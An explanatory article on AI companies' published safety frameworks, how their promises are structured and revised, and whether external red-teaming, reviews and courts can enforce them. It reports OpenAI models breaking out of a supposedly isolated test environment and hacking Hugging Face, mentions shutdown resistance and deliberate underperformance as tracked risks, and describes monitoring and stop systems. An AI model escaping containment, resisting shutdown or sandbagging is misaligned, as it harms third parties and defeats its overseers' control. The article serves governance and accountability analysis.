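# AI companies' published safety frameworks, and whether outside red-teaming can hold developers to them

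## What a safety framework promises, and three ways to check it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Most of the companies that publish one are frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal with severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the earliest of them, covers catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

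The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by independent experts, states that at least twelve companies had a framework by November 2025 and that their number had more than doubled within the year. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarising that review in its *Second key update* (2025), writes that implementation "can be mixed".

### One promise, step by step

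Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a test shows a model has capability X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before it takes step Z. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in which capability X is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A level of ability that triggers such a promise is called a capability threshold.

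To learn whether a model has reached the threshold, the company runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. The decisive experiment would be to give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use easier tests, most often sets of questions in chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these probably cannot guide a novice through the whole job, but one that does well may not be able to either, so after a good score the company needs to run a harder test or assume that the model can. A bad score is informative only if the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation, because better prompts, extra training or added tools can reveal an ability that a casual test misses. Since no test is exact,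 a company can also leave a buffer and act when the model seems close to the threshold.

A safeguard is any measure against harm from a model, such as training it to refuse requests, monitoring its use, isolating it, or securing its files. In the weapons example, Y has two parts. The company may offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting the dangerous advice, and it must store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Both parts are needed because users can often talk a model out of its refusals with certain patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaking"), and anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training altogether.

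Step Z is usually release to the public, but it can come earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model a risk score of low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. If Y is not ready, the company waits. This requirement to wait makes the promise demanding, and some companies leave it out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for release. Nine include capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development.

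### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR grew out of. It published its policy on 19 September 2023 and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter measures at each level. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models reached a level whose measures it could not yet meet. It also promised procedures for "verifiable compliance". METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions of the document.

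OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework that tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's capacity to act on its own. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) called it exploratory and described three components: identifying the abilities that could cause severe harm, testing models often enough to get early warning of them, and applying a mitigation plan when the warning comes.

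Four days later, on the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and xAI, the French company Mistral, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. According to the text in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

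- assess the risks of its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risk below those thresholds, and develop or release a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below them;
- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
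- assign responsibility and resources inside the company for keeping these commitments;
- report publicly on how it carries them out, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Under the final paragraph, number VIII, each company would explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company could satisfy this paragraph by explaining that it involved nobody. The text created no inspector and no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

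California's 2025 Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out similar duties for the companies that sign it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveys legislation up to June 2026 and reports that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law, while bills that asked for much more failed. The law thus adopted a practice the industry already had, and each company still writes much of the rule that binds it. Companies also continue to make voluntary pledges. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

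### Red-teaming and its targets

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make something fail, to learn whether it holds. In AI the word usually refers to attacks on a model or its safeguards, but an outsider can also red-team the safety framework itself and what the company says about itself.

Attacking the document means looking for ways to do something dangerous while keeping every promise in it. In its first framework, for example, Google said it would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready. The protocols it had in mind included more precise testing. Because of the "or", Google could have kept this promise without pausing anything, provided it judged the extra protocols sufficient.

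When testers target the model, they try to elicit the dangerous ability. One convincing demonstration is enough to refute the company's conclusion that the model is below a threshold. Failing to produce one is weaker evidence that the company is right, since another team with more time or better tools might succeed.

An attack on the safeguards tests whether a user, a thief or the model itself could get past them, assuming the model has the ability in question. The Carnegie Endowment describes a strict form in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, looks for ways around the safeguards and certifies them only if it finds none. Anthropic's first policy contained a similar standard. To comply at the higher safety levels, the company might have to show that red-teamers could not elicit catastrophic behaviour, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

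A company reports on itself mostly through three kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk the company's models pose at a given time. A safety case is a narrower argument that one system is safe enough for one use, structured so that a critic can challenge it step by step. To challenge any of these documents, a critic compares it with what happened, which requires records, logs and people to question.

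Most of this work falls to external evaluators, people or organizations outside the company who test its models, safeguards or claims. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the company for a period, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026, as NPR reported. Before an evaluator's report is published, the company may ask for redaction, the removal of material from the public version.

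### Is the plan good enough, are the claims true, did the company keep to it?

In arguments about safety frameworks, one side is often discussing the quality of the plan while the other is discussing whether the company followed it. Separating three questions helps avoid this confusion.

An adequacy review assesses whether a framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risk. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is largely an adequacy review. It found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

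Compliance means that the company did what its framework says. The paper *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent outside party assess this, because customers, investors and governments may have trouble finding out for themselves. It also lists drawbacks: a reviewer with access to secrets is a security risk, the work is expensive, and a bad finding damages the company's reputation. From the public's side, the damage to reputation is hard to count as a drawback, because it is a large part of why a review might change anything.

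A company can pass a compliance check and fail an adequacy check, as Google's first framework again shows. It named critical capability levels and a range of safeguards but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, did not match safeguards to levels, so Google would decide case by case. Suppose a model had reached the level for biological weapons and Google had judged the lightest safeguard on the list to be appropriate. A compliance reviewer would have found little to object to, while an adequacy reviewer would have objected that the framework required very little. The case is hypothetical, since Dragan and colleagues considered these risks beyond the reach of the models of the time, and Google had already said it intended to match safeguards to levels later. But if critics and courts punish only broken promises, companies have an incentive to promise less.

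The remaining question is whether the company's claims are true, such as a claim that a model falls below a threshold or that a test environment has no route to the internet. This is separate from compliance, because a company can follow its whole plan and still describe the results falsely, or break the plan and admit it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly concerns this question. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He brought the claims under consumer-protection and public-nuisance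 law. To win on deception, the state would have to show that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading, which is different from showing that it departed from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responds, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

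### Finding a fault and making a company act on it

Red-teaming, reviews and grades are forms of detection. They can show that a plan is weak, a claim is false or a promise has been broken. Enforcement means making the company act on those findings, such as by delaying a release, repairing a safeguard, correcting a statement or paying a penalty. An evaluator may be excellent at detection but have no means of enforcement.

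In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. According to NPR, it got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall, but it could not demand more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that make outside evaluation compulsory and set how extensive it must be.

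A company can give an evaluator some power by making its own decision depend on the result. Anthropic did this in 2023 when it committed not to deploy models at its third safety level until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. Under such a promise, a successful attack should stop a release. But the company still decides what counts as thorough, who does the testing and whether to keep the promise in the next version of the policy. Publicity can also put pressure on the company, depending on whether customers, investors or staff care about the finding.

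Courts and regulators can compel companies to act. Bonta, for example, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. But courts and regulators tend to lack knowledge of what the companies have done. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms have disclosed a series of breakouts by their AI agents, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta complains in the lawsuit that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them.

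## How a company writes, approves and changes its plan

A company writes its own safety framework, and its choices in writing it determine what outsiders can check later. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, contains the company's own rules for the most severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, explains how the company meets its obligations under California and EU law. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025, and Meta and xAI had published frameworks earlier that year.

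### Which harms count

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates passes five tests. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that pass are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is the use of AI to speed up AI research.

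Persuasion, one of the four risks in OpenAI's first framework, did not meet the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, the Research Categories, which it promises to study but sets no thresholds for. The same list includes a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, copy itself and resist shutdown, deliberately underperform on tests, and undermine its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, which is close to what two of these untracked categories describe.

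The Frontier Governance Framework uses a different list of risks because the laws behind it do. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore brought persuasion back into its commitments about a year after removing it, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it.

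Reviewers can check a company's compliance with its safety framework only on the harms the framework covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover persuasion, so reviewers would have no commitment to check on that harm, however persuasive OpenAI's models became.

### Turning a threat into a threshold

For each tracked area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how the AI would help them. It uses the threat model to set two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

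| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
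| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and must protect the model's files during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it wrote this version, so it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them.

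The wording of a threshold can make it stricter or looser in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each new model with the internet and AI models available at the time, the difference might always look small, and many small steps could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold. An outsider could test a model's knowledge of biology through the public product but could not test for the self-improvement threshold, because only OpenAI has the records of how fast its own researchers worked in 2024 and how fast they work now.

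Other companies use different triggers. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of them if the company could not reduce the risk, and would not release a model that gave significant help towards one. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company would deploy a system if it answered fewer than one in twenty dangerous requests and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. An outsider can check xAI's numerical limits more easily than Meta's conditions. But the limits cover how often a finished product misbehaves, and a reviewer can learn little from them about what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

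Google DeepMind's critical capability levels resemble OpenAI's thresholds in form. In 2025 Google partly filled a gap in its first framework by recommending a security level for each capability level. It also added a capability level for harmful manipulation that year, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The two companies had much the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about whether to include that risk.

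### The tests and the safeguards

OpenAI uses automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached it. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities.

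OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets it take account of a faulty test, but it also means that a score above the cutoff never proves a breach by itself. The framework does not list the cutoff scores, so a reviewer needs the system card or internal records to find them. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has sometimes used its judgment cautiously, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

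To choose safeguards, OpenAI identifies the ways a harm could happen, picks a measure against each, and decides how effective it has to be. OpenAI might argue that a malicious user can't cause the harm because the model reliably refuses, monitoring would catch the user in time, or only trusted people have access. If the concern is that the model might act harmfully on its own, OpenAI might argue that it lacks the ability, that it follows instructions reliably, or that its surroundings prevent it from doing damage. OpenAI gives examples in the framework but says they are not "a definitive checklist".

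AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found the second version better organised than the first and much better on the risk of models misbehaving inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The criticism seems right about the framework's central requirement. If OpenAI promises to minimise a risk sufficiently and also decides what is sufficient, a reviewer can confirm that it made a decision and recorded its reasons, but can hardly show that it broke the promise.

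A reviewer can more easily apply specific phrases to what a company did. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before "large-scale internal deployment". A reviewer of the July breakout would have to decide whether a large test run counts as a deployment to determine whether OpenAI's plan required those safeguards.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders from several departments. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, reviews the test results and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation,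 and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The advisory group has no veto, so the company still follows the framework if its leadership overrules the group. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so a compliance reviewer can ask for the records, and employees may request a summary. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes the group's role more loosely. It writes that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee, but doesn't specify how often.

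The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial on 18 August. In both accounts, senior staff now lead the work by subject, and the dispute is over whether they still belong to a team. This matters to a checker because the Frontier Governance Framework, published two months earlier, lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it.

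At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. Google DeepMind assigned internal councils to review its response plans. Neither company gives outsiders a vote.

Companies differ in how firmly they commit to outside review. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's abilities if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". It puts similar conditions on outside tests of its safeguards, and its advisory group "may opt" to seek an independent opinion. OpenAI could therefore release a model without any outside evaluation and still comply with its framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a separate section on external review. It covers how the company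 selects reviewers, when they are brought in, what they see and what their review contains, so a reviewer can compare what happened with the stated procedure.

OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found and why it decided to deploy, although it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property. Much of what a compliance review needs will stay inside the company, so employees are important witnesses. OpenAI lets staff report possible violations and promises to investigate them. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

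### What happens if a competitor is less careful

Several frameworks allow the company to lower its safeguards in response to another company's actions. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows this if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

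The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint achieves little once the same ability is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one model, refusing to release a second protects few people and leaves the market to the careless company. But this reasoning becomes easier to use as the competitor becomes more dangerous, because any additional model then seems to add less to the existing risk. The condition about overall risk is therefore weaker when safeguards matter most. OpenAI also judges most of the conditions itself, and an outsider can readily check only the public acknowledgement. Lowering safeguards for this reason without disclosing it would be a clear breach.

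Google made a similar reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic has long warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

OpenAI has since suggested shared industry limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would make such clauses less necessary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal around the end of November 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass one of the limits. OpenAI argues that common standards would spare careful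 companies a competitive disadvantage. It complains that it paused the training of its most capable models to its own detriment, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories would have trouble comparing their figures and that the measure does not capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. Third parties cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Outsiders would therefore depend on the company to report its own position under a shared threshold, which is also a weakness of the self-improvement threshold.

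### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

A company can also get out of a promise by changing the document. Once the revision takes effect, compliance reviews use the new text, so dropping the old promise doesn't count as a breach.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody was monitoring that model because, according to Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

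In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model in September, but no updated framework appears to have come out by early December. This is not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise. It did promise to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards, but checking whether it kept that promise would require knowing what safeguards it specified and when.

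Meanwhile, OpenAI has introduced new rules outside the framework. In August it made a form of monitoring mandatory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring samples every piece of text the model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires about 20% more computing. This requirement is more precise than most of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI set it out in an announcement, and it is unclear whether changing it would involve the approval and publication steps that apply to a framework.

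OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that the company should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

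By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its routine. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions as well as producing text, must link to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identification number and checks that the job still has permission to run whenever it requests output from the model. If a monitoring system orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all the jobs it covers lose access to their models. The post of 18 November adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI also tests the isolation of its training environment by having teams of its own strongest models try to escape from it.

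These changes move the main checkpoint earlier. Version 2 concentrates on the decision to deploy and covers development mainly for the most capable models, whereas the July breakout happened during testing. A safety case for each job also leaves a record, so after an incident an investigator could ask what OpenAI had argued would keep that job safe and which part of the argument failed. But in late September, OpenAI's standard for safety cases was still a set of early guidelines. Until OpenAI publishes the codified version, outsiders can ask whether a job had an approved safety case but have no settled text to judge the approval against.

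### Two promises that Anthropic changed

In September 2023, Anthropic had defined the second and third of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to stop the company from building models at one level without knowing what would count as the next. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the promise covered both the abilities that would place a model at the fourth level and the tests that would give warning of them.

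In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. It called this a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. The newsletter Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic's original policy had promised to define the fourth level, but the version in force at the release, updated eight days earlier, did not define it. Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had ruled out the need for fourth-level protections.

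An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as sets of safety measures and dropped the requirement that the company define the next level in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for fourth-level protections. Obsolete accepted that the policy contained general thresholds, but noted that it lacked the detailed warning tests. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did discuss it.

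Anthropic also denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked, citing its approval procedure involving the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete questioned how strong that check was. Time magazine had reported that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on compliance, because it had replaced the promise through its own procedure seven months before the release and had left public evidence of the change. But the 2023 promise concerned one future moment, and Anthropic withdrew it before that moment arrived, so anyone who had relied on it in 2023 got only part of what it offered. A reviewer who reads only the current version would not learn that the promise had existed.

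The second case concerns the policy's central promise, the 2023 pledge to pause when safeguards were not ready. In version 2.2, published in May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which it separates from what Anthropic commits to do alone. It then sets out a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. The safety levels, which earlier versions were built around, now appear in an appendix of notes.

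When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of experience had taught it about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings". It said the revision was meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. In April it issued version 3.1, which stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when the policy does not require a pause. Version 3.4, apparently the latest, has the same main sections as version 3.0.

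Every company is free to pause, but that is different from having a duty to pause. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, independently of any security incident. If Anthropic had decided against the delay, no outsider could have cited its policy to object. In exchange, outsiders gained a promise of reports and reviews, so they can now more easily find out how much risk Anthropic thinks it is taking, but they have less ground for insisting that it stop.

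### The argument over plans that can change

A major reason to let companies revise their frameworks is that they knew so little when they wrote them. The first thresholds were largely guesses about abilities that no model yet had. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels, and by 2025 the company had removed the lower two because it did not use them in its work. It also split one risk, a model's capacity to act on its own, into three because the dangers and the tests were different. A company that had to keep its original text would have continued to measure the wrong things. Revision can also make a plan stricter. By AI Lab Watch's count, OpenAI's first framework had one sentence on alignment, while its second requires safeguards against misbehaving models in some internal uses.

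A company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer promises, or word them so vaguely that they committed it to nothing. Anthropic might not have pledged to pause in 2023 if it had expected to keep that pledge whatever its competitors did.

A promise to wait is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away, but it is useful only if the company keeps it once waiting becomes difficult. The company then has the strongest reason to revise the promise, and the leaders who propose the revision are the ones who would bear the burden of waiting. Both of Anthropic's changes fit this pattern to some degree, since the company removed each promise as its models approached the point where it would have applied. The timing does not establish a motive, because honest corrections also tend to come at this stage, when companies learn most about a threshold.

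Obsolete suggests separating changes that clarify a promise from those that withdraw one, and flagging the second kind prominently. This would let companies correct their guesses while making it harder to drop a commitment unnoticed. OpenAI has taken a step towards this in its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to publishing important changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days of making them. But the public may still not learn that a promise has been withdrawn until after it has stopped applying. An outsider who wants to hold a company to its plan therefore needs to keep the old versions, and to compare a decision with the promises in force when the company began training the model as well as those in force at release.

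## Grading the document from outside

Anyone can download a safety framework, so critics can assess it without the company's permission or any special access. They can work out what the company has committed to, compare that with earlier versions and with other companies' frameworks, and write down in advance what would count as a breach. Several groups have also scored the frameworks. These are adequacy reviews, since nobody can tell from a document alone whether the company followed it.

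### Taking one clause apart

To check a promise, a reader needs to know what event triggers it, what the company must then do, by when, who decides, and what evidence the public will see. If any of these is missing or vague, the company has some freedom to act as it likes without breaking the promise.

A clause in OpenAI's framework permits the company to lower its safeguards if another developer has a dangerous model without comparable protection. The clause is a useful example because it has so many conditions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) quotes most of it. In the table, bold type marks the words that leave OpenAI a choice.

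| Part | OpenAI's wording | What OpenAI can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI is "able to **rigorously** confirm" that the other developer has such a model | How much proof is enough |
| Action | OpenAI "**could** adjust **accordingly** the level of safeguards" | Whether to act, and how far to lower them |
| Limit on risk | "**we assess** that doing so does not **meaningfully** increase the overall risk" | The assessment itself, and what counts as a meaningful increase |
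| Limit on safeguards | They stay "at a level **more protective** than the other AI developer" | How to compare its own safeguards with a rival's |
| Decision-maker | "**we**" | Who at OpenAI makes the decision |
| Deadline | None | When to announce the change, though "are making the adjustment" suggests doing so at the time |
| Public evidence | "publicly acknowledge" the change and "share **information** to validate this claim" | What to share, and with whom |

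A critic can then check only whether OpenAI announced the change and whether it shared evidence that its safeguards were still better than the competitor's. If it announced the change but shared no such evidence, the critic would have a reasonable complaint.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve frameworks and gives examples of tighter clauses. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. G42 promises a detailed report on its test results at least every six months, but the report goes to its own governance board and executives, so the public cannot see whether the company met the deadline.

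Reviewers can also closely compare two versions of the same framework. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates" and omits the example. Google had also promised that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming, but later wrote that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may notify them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves, but reviewers will then have less to check when they assess whether the company kept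 its promise.

### What OpenAI's plan demands, and what it only allows

Coggins and colleagues made this kind of reading systematic by borrowing from affordance theory, the study of what an object makes possible for the people who use it. In their scheme, an object can demand or refuse an action, which the user cannot get around. It can also request, encourage or discourage an action, which the user can ignore, or it can allow the action. They treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this way and sorted its clauses by their force on three users: OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee that oversees safety.

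They found almost nothing in the strongest categories. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group, decides how much money and staff the work gets, and can act without consulting the group. The only clause they classed as a refusal denies the group a veto. They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. OpenAI gave priority to testing in only three categories, and covered each only in part. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any practice that would reduce risk.

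The conclusion is correct in a narrow sense, since the leadership can overrule the advisory group. But one reason Coggins and colleagues give for finding no demands in the framework is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That would be true of any company policy document, however strictly worded, so it doesn't distinguish a weak plan from a strong one. The method's distinction between what a company says it will do and what it merely permits itself to do is more useful for comparing plans.

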